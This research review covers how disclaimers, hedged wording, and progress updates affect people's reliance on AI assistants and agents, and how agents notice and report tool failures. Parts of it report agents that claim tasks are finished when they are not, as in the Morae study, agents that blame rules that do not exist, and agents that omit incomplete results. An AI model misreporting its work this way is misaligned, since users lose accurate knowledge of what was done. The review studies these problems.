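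Even in this short experiment, people judged the assistant as a whole quite differently from its individual replies. They disliked nearly every refusal, yet they rated the assistant that never refused only 0.09 points higher overall than the average for those that did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .36). If developers rewarded the model for whole sessions instead of single replies, an honest refusal might reduce its reward very little, though it would not increase it.

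## Do disclaimers and stated uncertainty reduce overreliance?

When an assistant may get a question wrong, it can answer with a warning instead of refusing. For example, if someone asks how much of a medicine to give their dog, the assistant might suggest a dose and add one of three kinds of warning.

| Warning | Example | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | "This assistant can make mistakes." | With every answer |
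| Statement of a limit | "I can't see your vet's records." | At the start, or whenever the limit matters |
| Uncertainty about one answer | "I'm not sure about this dose, because my two sources disagree." | With doubtful answers only |

A standing notice, like the note under the flight booking, can't help the owner tell a right dose from a wrong one. A stated limit helps a little more, because the owner knows to be careful with answers that depend on the dog's medical history, but it doesn't show which of those answers are wrong. Only uncertainty expressed about a particular answer can help the owner tell right answers from wrong ones, and only if the assistant is wrong more often when it expresses doubt. The other warnings can still prompt the owner to check the dose.

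### A hundred answers

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 80 are right. Users decide well when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

| Warning | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 (95%) | 16 (80%) | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| General | 64 (80%) | 13 (65%) | 64 + 7 = 71 |
| On doubtful answers | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 72 + 12 = 84 |

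The general warning makes users 15 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Overreliance falls from 16 cases to 13, but underreliance rises from 4 to 16, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones. The warning is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a question about a dog's medicine, but probably not for a trivia question.

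Warnings on doubtful answers can help even when half the marked answers are right. The figures in the bottom row could come from an assistant that marks 16 of its 20 wrong answers as doubtful, and also 16 of its 80 right ones. To produce those figures, users would have to accept 70% of the marked right answers and 30% of the marked wrong ones, and treat unmarked answers as they would without warnings. If the assistant instead marked half its answers at random, the same users would make only 75 good decisions, fewer than with no warnings.

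### How do people respond to general warnings?

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a general warning on people who had already tried to answer for themselves. Each of the 400 US crowdworkers answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again.

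One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the assistant might not know the full context. A second group saw doubtful words highlighted. A third got an argument or calculation that stopped before giving the answer. The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
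|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer worked better than the general warning in the illustration. People followed bad advice less often, and there was no sign that they followed good advice less. Perhaps the reminder made them reread the question, which contained everything they needed to judge the answer. When the task involved a photograph of beans that nobody could count, the disclaimer made people shift their answers less towards the advice but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

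The result for the logic questions is fragile, however. The ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed was significantly higher with the disclaimer than without it (p = .04), but the researchers made three such comparisons on this task alone. Participants also had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, a step that already encourages thinking and that most people skip when they consult an assistant.

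Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They asked 186 fourth-year medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. Each student then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their minds in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it.

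The evidence doesn't fully support the title. These students mostly ignored the advice, so a warning had little overreliance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, and the notice could have halved the odds that a student changed diagnosis or more than doubled them. The researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, so changing a diagnosis wasn't clearly a mistake. The experiment therefore measured how much students used the advice, not how often they accepted wrong advice.

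Statements about specific limits have somewhat more support. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues, which found that disclaimers about a language model's limitations can reduce excessive trust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with plausible but false answers, found the weakest and most mixed effects for general warnings. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in work by Cabrera and colleagues they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. For example, "I often misread handwritten doses" would give the dog's owner something definite to check.

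People may learn more from the answers they see than from what a system's makers tell them about it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK rate an AI system's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Five groups received different introductions. One group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the prediction even though the lesion was the same. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of single predictions matched the system's real performance. But the set of images people saw explained much more of the variation in this match than the introduction did, and the match did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants only rated the predictions, so the study doesn't show whether they would have acted on them.

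### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied uncertainty attached to single answers. US crowdworkers answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft Copilot's replies and attributed to a fictional AI search engine. Half of these answers were wrong.

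One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for a third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The final sample was 404 people, after the researchers excluded 252 others under quality rules set in advance.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
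|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Starting answers with "I'm not sure" reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but these could be due to chance. Neither kind of hedge removed overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people whose AI never hedged answered correctly only 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who had no AI. When a wrong answer began with "I'm not sure", people still agreed with it about 48% of the time.

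Kim and colleagues placed these hedges at random, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. Random warnings led to fewer good decisions in the illustration, but here accuracy improved, probably because half of the AI's answers were wrong and people benefited from being more suspicious of all of them.

Kim and colleagues estimated how often people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, with and without a hedge. The last two columns below combine these estimates in a rough calculation for an assistant that is right half the time, as in the experiment, and for one that is right 80% of the time.

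| Answer | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Good decisions if 50% are right | Good decisions if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge, "I'm not sure" group | 92.2% | 43.6% | 68% | 82% |
| "I'm not sure" | 89.2% | 52.0% | 71% | 82% |
| No hedge, "It's not clear" group | 94.8% | 32.8% | 64% | 82% |
| "It's not clear" | 83.1% | 48.0% | 66% | 76% |

With the better assistant, a randomly placed "I'm not sure" would make almost no difference, and "It's not clear" would reduce the share of good decisions by about six percentage points. People might treat a more accurate assistant differently, so the exact figures mean little. But an experiment in which half the answers are wrong tends to make any warning look more useful than it would be with an assistant that is usually right. The experiments by Bo and Villavicencio and their colleagues also gave right and wrong advice equally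 often.

Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why they thought the system used them. Most (102) thought it had been unable to answer that particular question properly, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few suspected other motives, such as avoiding liability or seeming more human. People who saw "I'm not sure" mentioned limitations of the system itself more often than people who saw "It's not clear" (20.7% against 7.4%), and mentioned poor sources or a hard question less often (41.3% against 51.5%). This may help explain why the personal wording, "I'm not sure", had more effect, since people who doubt the system can look elsewhere unless they also think the evidence is unclear, in which case they may not expect to find a better answer.

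The personal wording also made people less willing to use the system. Their willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group that saw no hedges. A company that wants users to return has a reason to avoid this wording, even if it helps them catch mistakes.

### Degrees of certainty

Small changes in an answer's wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases.

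| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

The percentages go up in steps of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise, but the gap between "not sure" and "sure" is far too large to be. People in Kim's experiment still agreed with about 73% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure", but some had looked up the question and reached the same conclusion.

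Statements of confidence also affect people, whether or not they are justified. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people six answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, along with the system's reasoning. The reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, a statement of hesitation or neither. Participants accepted 96% of the answers with stated certainty, 91% of those with neither and 84% of those with stated hesitation.

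The certainty statements were unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. In the Miami example, the system gave the right answer even when its reasoning contained a mistake, so anyone who distrusted the answer because the system sounded unsure would have relied on it too little. A model that often sounds certain when it is wrong could do more harm than one that makes no statements about its certainty.

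### Does more detailed uncertainty help?

A long answer can contain one doubtful claim among ten solid ones, and a single "I'm not sure" doesn't show which claim is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty would help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, another saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red.

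Participants who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty display. Those who saw the diagram did fewer web searches and opened fewer links to check the answers, though they didn't agree with the AI more often. The diagram and the single score both made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

Perhaps people assumed that the unshaded words were safe, or felt that studying the diagram was itself a check. Each level of detail had its own visual design and its own method of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. The scores were also imperfect. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers with accurate scores, because current methods often remain overconfident when a model is wrong.

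Shaded words are also easy to misread. The shading shows how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the claim is to be true. A model may give "large" and "big" similar probabilities in one sentence and give a false date a probability near 100% in the next.

In Bo's experiment, by contrast, highlighting made people less likely to follow bad advice and lowered their ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness. Bo and colleagues had people answer first and reminded them on every page what the colours meant, which may explain the difference. Either way, designers can't assume that marking doubtful words will make people more careful.

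### Do warned users check?

A warning may make users suspicious without making them check the answer, and users who do check may still miss the mistake. Blanchard and colleagues point out that most studies measure only whether people end up relying on the answer, which leaves the steps in between to be guessed.

Kim's participants said they had searched the web more often after a hedge, for 34.1% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure" compared with 23.0% of the unhedged answers in the same group. But such reports can be unreliable. Across the groups with AI answers, people said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

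Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by recording page visits. Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked regardless of the context, while others trusted the chatbot by default. The study didn't test warnings, but its results suggest that a standing notice may do little for either group, because the first would check anyway and the second would have to break a habit. People who checked with another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not.

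Making answers easier to check may work better than asking users to check them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Each verdict came with a certainty percentage and two documents that participants could open in the same window. Participants named the documents as the most useful information whether the system's stated certainty was high or low. They used the documents less when the system also explained its verdict in words, but returned to the documents when the explanation seemed flawed. Because their task was to judge the verdicts, they were probably more inclined to check than most users. Still, a dog's owner is more likely to catch a wrong dose if the vet's dosing table is next to the answer than if a notice tells them to check important information.

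### Habituation and apparent honesty

People tend to stop reacting to something that keeps happening without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. Someone who has seen the same disclaimer under hundreds of good answers has little reason to read it again. When false alarms have this effect, safety researchers call it alarm fatigue.

Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that it might lose its effect with longer use. They suggest varying the wording, or showing it only when errors are especially likely. Both changes could get people to read the disclaimer again, but only the second could also help them work out which answers are wrong.

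There is little direct evidence of habituation to AI disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI. The texts had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or a banner at the top. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them.

Todkar nevertheless takes the participants' ratings as a sign that they ignored the banners. They rated the influence of banners on the AI texts at 3.11 out of 5, a negligible difference from the 3.12 for texts without a disclaimer. But the second figure rates the influence of a disclaimer that wasn't there, which suggests that the question didn't measure what it was supposed to. One short session also can't show how people react after months of seeing the same notice.

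The paper also argues that a disclaimer can raise trust by making a system seem honest. This is plausible, because people often think better of an adviser who admits to limits. But the argument is based on open comments rather than a measured rise in trust. One participant, for example, said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

The larger experiments don't support the honesty effect, though they tested hedges on single answers, not standing notices. Neither of Kim's hedges significantly changed how trustworthy people thought the system was, or how well they felt they understood when it might be wrong. In Sun's experiment, statements of hesitation lowered trust in the system as a whole. For now, the honesty effect is only a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving new users the same assistant with or without a standing notice, then comparing how many wrong answers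 each group accepts over several weeks.

### When the disclaimer disappears

Medical disclaimers have become rarer in chatbots' answers. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study of models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen others, from 2022 to 2025. The researchers gave the models 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images, and looked for statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. About 1% of the outputs from 2025 included one.

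The researchers didn't count simple advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so answers may have included cautions more often than this figure suggests. Such advice could be more useful than a disclaimer because it gives the user something to do. The screen may also show a permanent notice when the answer contains no warning.

Users who remember earlier models might take the missing disclaimer as assurance that the new model is qualified, or that its makers are now confident in its medical answers. But new users have no earlier answers to compare with, and regular users may have stopped noticing disclaimers long before they disappeared. None of these experiments tested the effect of removing a familiar disclaimer.

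Kim's results show no consistent sign that users take a missing hedge as assurance. People in the hedged groups also saw answers without hedges. If they took the missing hedge as assurance, they should have accepted those answers more often than people who never saw hedges, who agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time. The figure was 84.7% in the "It's not clear" group but 79.5% in the "I'm not sure" group. But one participant described making this inference: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

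If the assistant hedges in the right places, users can reasonably infer that an unhedged answer is more likely to be right. In the illustration with 100 answers, the assistant leaves 68 unhedged, and 64 of those are right. Users who accepted every unhedged answer would make about 86 good decisions instead of 84. But when medical answers rarely have disclaimers, the lack of one gives the dog's owner almost no information about whether this dose is right.

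## Should an agent report progress while it works?

A warning in the final answer comes too late if an agent bought the wrong ticket three steps earlier. The agent can instead send progress updates during the task, telling the user what it plans to do, is doing or has found.

Users sometimes wait a long time for an agent to finish. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Some users treat a long wait as a fault. Anthropic had Claude classify why users interrupted, and Claude attributed 17% of interruptions to the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much.

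A task with many steps has many chances to go wrong. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.98^10).

Users often do something else while an agent works. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* reports interviews with 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven used their phones or social media. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, and one stopped a run after seeing it "looking at the wrong folder". But they mostly found the agent's running record hard to follow, and one regularly missed the moment the agent finished, even while watching for it.

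Regular progress updates can help users notice when an agent has failed. In the earlier illustration, 30 seconds of silence was weak evidence of failure when long replies were common. If an agent normally reports every five seconds, the same silence is a good reason to check on it. This works only if real progress triggers the updates, because an animation on a timer can keep running after the agent has crashed.

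### Silence or an update every five seconds?

Companies differ widely in how much progress their agents report. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the coding tool Cursor as nearly silent until it finishes, while the agent Manus narrates each step and the search assistant Perplexity previews its steps but doesn't show interim results.

In a study comparing silence with updates, 45 people from a car company sat in a mock-up of a car and read requests aloud to a voice assistant. The shorter task, planning a route to work with a stop at McDonald's, took 26 seconds. The longer one took 45 seconds and required the assistant to look up a contact, find an address in an email, check the battery and add a charging stop.

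One version of the assistant made a clicking sound, displayed "I am planning..." and then stayed silent for 18 or 33 seconds before giving its full answer. The other announced its plans and interim results every five seconds and ended with a shorter answer. Both finished at the same time. Participants tried each version while parked and during simulated driving. The mock-up had no working steering wheel, and participants corrected the simulated car's drift across its lane by clicking a mouse.

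The table reports effect sizes, which measure differences in units of standard deviation so that readers can compare measures with different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Rating | Change with updates | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | Higher | 1.01 | below .001 |
| User experience | Higher | 0.54 | .002 |
| Trust | Higher | 0.38 | .042 |
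| Task load | Lower | 0.26 | .034 |

Updates made a long wait feel faster than a shorter silent one. Participants rated speed at 4.97 out of 7 for a 45-second task with updates and 4.10 for a 26-second task without them. The effect on trust was much smaller, about 0.3 points out of 7.

The extra messages reduced task load by about 4 points out of 100, mainly because people were less frustrated, although Kirmayr and colleagues had expected an increase. The silent version also delivered all its information at once, which one participant called a "complete dump" that was "harder to absorb". Some of the benefit may therefore have come from receiving information in smaller pieces rather than from filling the silence.

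All four measures were ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether spoken updates distracted people from steering. Using a mouse to follow a drifting lane is also a poor substitute for driving in traffic. Kirmayr and colleagues argue that updates need real content, not just "working on it", but they didn't test a message like that. They cite Zhang's experiment in support, although explanations in that experiment raised trust only when there was almost no wait.

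In interviews afterwards, participants said they would want detailed updates at first and fewer as the assistant proved reliable. They implied that the detailed updates should resume if it lost their trust. For low-stakes choices, such as a fast-food stop, many wanted it to go ahead with little discussion. Most wanted checkpoints before it did anything with serious consequences, such as sending an email. They agreed that it should ask when a request was ambiguous, however much they trusted it.

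Participants disagreed about whether the assistant should report progress differently when they had music on or passengers with them. Some wanted a single summary at the end so that updates wouldn't interrupt a podcast or conversation, while others wanted the same updates whatever else was happening. Many asked for a way to mute the assistant.

People made these predictions after about an hour in a laboratory, and they may not have considered a risk of having the agent report less over time. An agent that has handled 50 bookings correctly will be sending fewer updates by the 51st, when its user is probably also checking less. If that booking fails, the user has fewer chances to notice.

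### Do updates help people catch mistakes?

Trusting an agent more helps users only if the agent deserves it. Suppose an agent reports "I've found a seat on Friday", "I'm changing your ticket" and "All done", but the airline rejected the change. The updates would make the wait feel shorter and the agent seem more reliable. They could also leave the traveller worse off than silence, because a traveller who heard nothing might have checked the booking.

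Kirmayr's experiment can't show whether updates help in such a case. The scripts had the assistant complete both tasks, and the researchers told participants that the study wasn't about AI performance. Participants rated the version with updates higher on a scale for detecting and handling risks, but they had no mistake to detect.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* describes a study in which sixteen people prototyped a web application or generated a video, with and without a side chat that pointed out decisions the agent had made on its own. With the side chat, participants spent less time away from the task and noticed details missing from their own instructions, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work. Noticing these omissions is different from noticing a wrong result, though. Participants also reported more mental workload with the side chat, partly because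 they had to relate its suggestions to what the agent was doing.

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an agent's errors. Thirty people solved two-digit arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet in another window. The researchers told the agent to put two wrong scores in each column of 16. Participants worked in eight-minute sessions, two with each kind of feedback and two without the agent.

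One kind of feedback was an ordinary chat log, and another added a small window with text summaries of what the agent was doing. The third, Sidekick, showed a summary, a screenshot and a status colour in the small window. When participants returned to the spreadsheet, Sidekick paused the agent and replayed its actions with narration. Sidekick also described and highlighted each step while participants watched the agent work.

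| Feedback | Average errors in the spreadsheet | Spreadsheet points | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log | 2.51 | 78.9 | 148.3 |
| Chat log and text window | 2.32 | 68.9 | 138.9 |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 98.4 | 162.6 |

Sidekick cut errors by almost half compared with the chat log. Participants didn't spend significantly more time monitoring the agent or do significantly worse at arithmetic. They rated their trust about the same with all three kinds of feedback, so trust ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

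The text window didn't significantly reduce errors. Its colour never changed, which one participant said "made it seem everything was fine". Another found it impossible to read the text and calculate at the same time.

The experiment tested all of Sidekick's features together, so it's unclear which ones helped. Another AI model compared screenshots from before and after each action to judge whether the action had worked. The window turned yellow after more than three failures in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight, when Sidekick also paused the agent. Two isolated wrong scores might not change the colour, so the replays may have exposed many of the errors. Still, 21 participants said the colours helped them see how the agent was doing.

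The study also gave people unusually strong reasons to check. A correct score earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, so fixing a mistake was worth as much as 15 correct arithmetic answers. Chang and colleagues chose this penalty because people in pilot studies overlooked errors when it was smaller. Participants also learned their scores after each session. Someone who has delegated a dull task at work and has no reason to expect planted errors may well ignore the replay.

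Even with these incentives, Sidekick's lead over the chat log in total points was not statistically significant (p = .079). Some participants preferred the simpler chat. One said that "too many things going on split my attention" and asked for a colour cue on demand.

### Should the agent stop and ask?

Some mistakes are choices the agent made without consulting the user. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with blind and low-vision people, who can't easily follow an agent's actions on a screen. Four people used an agent for everyday web tasks for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but the researchers judged only 189 (39%) to be correct.

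| Outcome of tasks the agent reported as completed | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct | 189 |
| Clear failure to carry out the task | 113 |
| User had left out necessary details | 107 |
| Several options fitted the request and the agent picked one | 75 |

One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and the agent chose one of several equally cheap products without mentioning the others. Researchers interviewed participants about a sample of the tasks and found that in 95% of such situations, participants had not realised they had a choice.

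The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses when it needs a preference or a missing detail and presents the options in a form screen readers can read. It also plays sounds as it clicks and types, confirms each completed action and can check the final result on request. Ten blind or low-vision people tried nine tasks with Morae and two other agents, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source TaxyAI.

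| Average result | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the agent's actions (out of 7) | 6.20 | 4.90 | 3.50 |
| Awareness of the results (out of 7) | 6.40 | 4.60 | 2.60 |
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Completion time | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |

People completed more tasks with Morae and made more choices that matched their preferences, so its benefits went beyond ratings. They spent most of the extra time making those choices. Part of Morae's advantage over Operator may be specific to this group, whose screen readers couldn't read the streamed screenshots Operator used to show its work.

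Awareness is harder to interpret because participants rated how aware they felt, and the researchers don't report whether participants could correctly say which tasks had failed. More than a third of the tasks still weren't completed with Morae, so a score of 6.40 for awareness of results is encouraging only if participants knew which tasks those were.

A separate test, run without users, measured how well the agents chose when to pause on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. About 60% of Morae's pauses were correct, and it paused at about 70% of the points where it should have. It succeeded on 65.6% of the tasks that required a pause, compared with 50.8% for Operator, but on only 44.8% of the tasks that didn't, compared with 55.5% for Operator. An agent that is more willing to ask can therefore catch more of the choices users haven't stated and still do worse on tasks where it doesn't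 need to ask.

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging, but the company notes that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting.

### How much narration is too much?

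An update every five seconds produces at most nine messages in a 45-second task, but 540 in a 45-minute one. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calm Agent* that an agent working in the background shouldn't keep drawing attention away from the user's main work. They propose making the task's current state available on demand, because a user may need to look at it for only a few seconds while it runs for hours.

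In Jin and colleagues' desktop prototype, each task can shrink to a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. The user can open it to see what is happening or change a setting without reading through a conversation. A question that can wait stays there until the user returns, while an urgent decision should get a stronger signal. If the agent can't establish the state of the task, the interface should show that too. Jin and colleagues illustrate the design with example scenarios but offer no experiment comparing it with narration.

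Other evidence suggests that many people would like a quieter design. People interviewed for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* wanted help that was easy to ignore, and one said that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system". The paper also cites research by Fernandes and colleagues, which found that long reasoning traces could make people perform worse and misjudge how well they were doing. In *Visual Feedback for In-Car Voice Assistants*, a laboratory study of 24 people, 18 preferred a coloured light effect to conventional visual feedback or none.

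This doesn't contradict Kirmayr's results, because the waits in that study lasted less than a minute and updates improved perceived speed most when people were parked with nothing else to do during the longer task. Regular updates suit someone who is waiting for the agent. For someone who has moved on to other work, a status they can check is more suitable, though it is harder to decide when the agent should interrupt them.

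Suppose an interruption costs the user *c* minutes of attention. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has made a mistake, *d* the chance that the interruption leads the user to catch it, and *L* the time this would save. Interrupting is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If an interruption costs one minute, the results might look like this.

| Situation | Chance of a mistake | Chance the user catches it | Minutes saved if caught | Average saving |
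|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight change, clear message | 5% | 50% | 120 | 3 minutes |
| Flight change, message the user barely reads | 5% | 10% | 120 | 0.6 minutes |
| Music playlist, clear message | 5% | 50% | 2 | 0.05 minutes |

Only the first interruption is worthwhile. The third fails because the stakes are low, which fits what Kirmayr's interviewees said about fast food and email. The second concerns the same ticket as the first but fails because the user has stopped paying attention, perhaps after dozens of routine updates. Frequent updates can therefore make the one important message less useful, as false alarms do. Updates can have other benefits, such as reassurance, but these don't help the user catch the mistake.

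Developers don't seem to publish how they make this trade-off. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compares five widely used coding agents and finds no public documentation that any of them meaningfully weighs how disruptive an interruption would be or has an explicit option to stay silent. The companies may still account for both internally.

Agents should ideally learn how often each user wants to hear from them, but current agents are bad at this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested agents on four simulated users, based on characters from television comedies, over 99 sessions representing four months. The agents had to learn preferences such as when to ask for confirmation, some of which differed between work and personal life or changed after a bad experience. Agents with memory systems that retrieved past information did no better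 than agents with no memory. Agents that saved notes in files did better, but they applied preferences in the wrong contexts. Real people may give clearer or vaguer feedback than simulated ones. For now, a setting that users can change themselves, like the mute control Kirmayr's participants wanted, is probably more dependable than an agent's guess about when they want to be left alone.

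## How often do agents tell the user that something went wrong?

An agent can report only the failures it notices, and it doesn't report all of those. Suppose it looks up a fare and the airline's system returns something unusable. The agent may mistake the result for a real fare. It may recognise the problem and answer anyway, or blame a rule that doesn't exist. Even an agent that handles the lookup well can later tell the user it has made a booking when it hasn't.

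Researchers have tested these steps separately, on tasks where they know what happened and can compare it with what the agent wrote. Most of the tests use simulated users or no users, so they show what agents report but not whether people notice what agents leave out.

### Does the agent notice?

Some failures are hard to notice because the tool doesn't report them. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) give the example of a database that holds 10,000 records but returns only the first 1,000, which the agent then presents as "the records". They audited 15 biology resources that agents can reach through a shared collection of tools, and confirmed 91 failures of this general kind by hand. Of these, 52 arose in the resources' own programming interfaces and 25 in the software that connects those interfaces to the agent. Few began with the agent misreading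 a good result.

Singh and colleagues also noticed that their agent generally told the user about an obvious failure, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete. They didn't count how often this happened, and they chose resources with suspected faults, so the audit shows how failures become silent but not how common they are.

Kraishan counted how often agents treated a faulty tool result as a problem. The experiment ran six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, for a total of 1,920 runs. In most runs, one tool call returned either an explicit error or a corrupted value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. Another language model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

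| What the tool returned | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents saw a problem in about a quarter of the runs where nothing was wrong (bottom row), so some of the apparent detections of wrong values (middle row) may have been false alarms that coincided with a real error. Compared with this baseline, an explicit error raised the rate by 64.5 percentage points and a wrong value by only 32.

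Agents noticed timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters about equally often, although each needs a different repair. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error signal more than to the content of the result. To catch a corrupted value, an agent has to notice an inconsistency, such as a car's fuel level being higher than its tank can hold.

Neither reasoning at length before acting nor an instruction to check results improved fault detection in the experiment. Reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often, but were no more likely to recover. The detection gap was clearest for the Qwen pair, so it may not hold for reasoning models in general. With an added instruction to check briefly whether each result was as expected, the two Claude models' detection of wrong values went from 60.6%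 to 59.6%.

The judge's labels were based only on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as missing it. On 92 runs, the judge's labels matched a human coder's 86% of the time. None of the six models is among the strongest now available, and newer models may do better.

When an agent misses a wrong value, the task often suffers no lasting damage. Runs with a corrupted value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, and two fault-free runs matched each other only slightly more often (63.3%). But this measure covers only what the agent changed, so it misses errors in what the agent told the user. A traveller could find the right ticket in the airline's system and still have been told the wrong baggage allowance.

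### Error messages that agents read

When an agent does see an error, the wording strongly affects what it does next. For *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Nearly all the messages gave the cause of the failure, and 949 also gave advice on what to do next. Much of this advice is meant for human programmers. Of the 67 messages that advised on login problems, 62 recommended running a command in a terminal, changing a configuration file or visiting a web page, none of which an agent can do if it can only call the server's tools.

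The researchers then tested five OpenAI models that had no terminal or browser. They interrupted tasks with a failed tool call and varied only the text of the error. Each kind of failure had 24 scenarios, and each model attempted each version three times. The table shows how often the models recovered and completed the interrupted step.

| Error text | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% |
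| Cause only | 82% | 5% |
| Cause and advice typical of real servers | 45% | 6% |
| Cause and the name of the tool to call | 84% | 88% |

For the expired login, the error message typically advised running a terminal command. All five models had a tool for logging in again, and they usually used it when the error message included only the cause. Many stopped when the message recommended a command they couldn't run. For the rate limit, the typical advice was "Wait before retrying," and most agents ended their turn and never retried.

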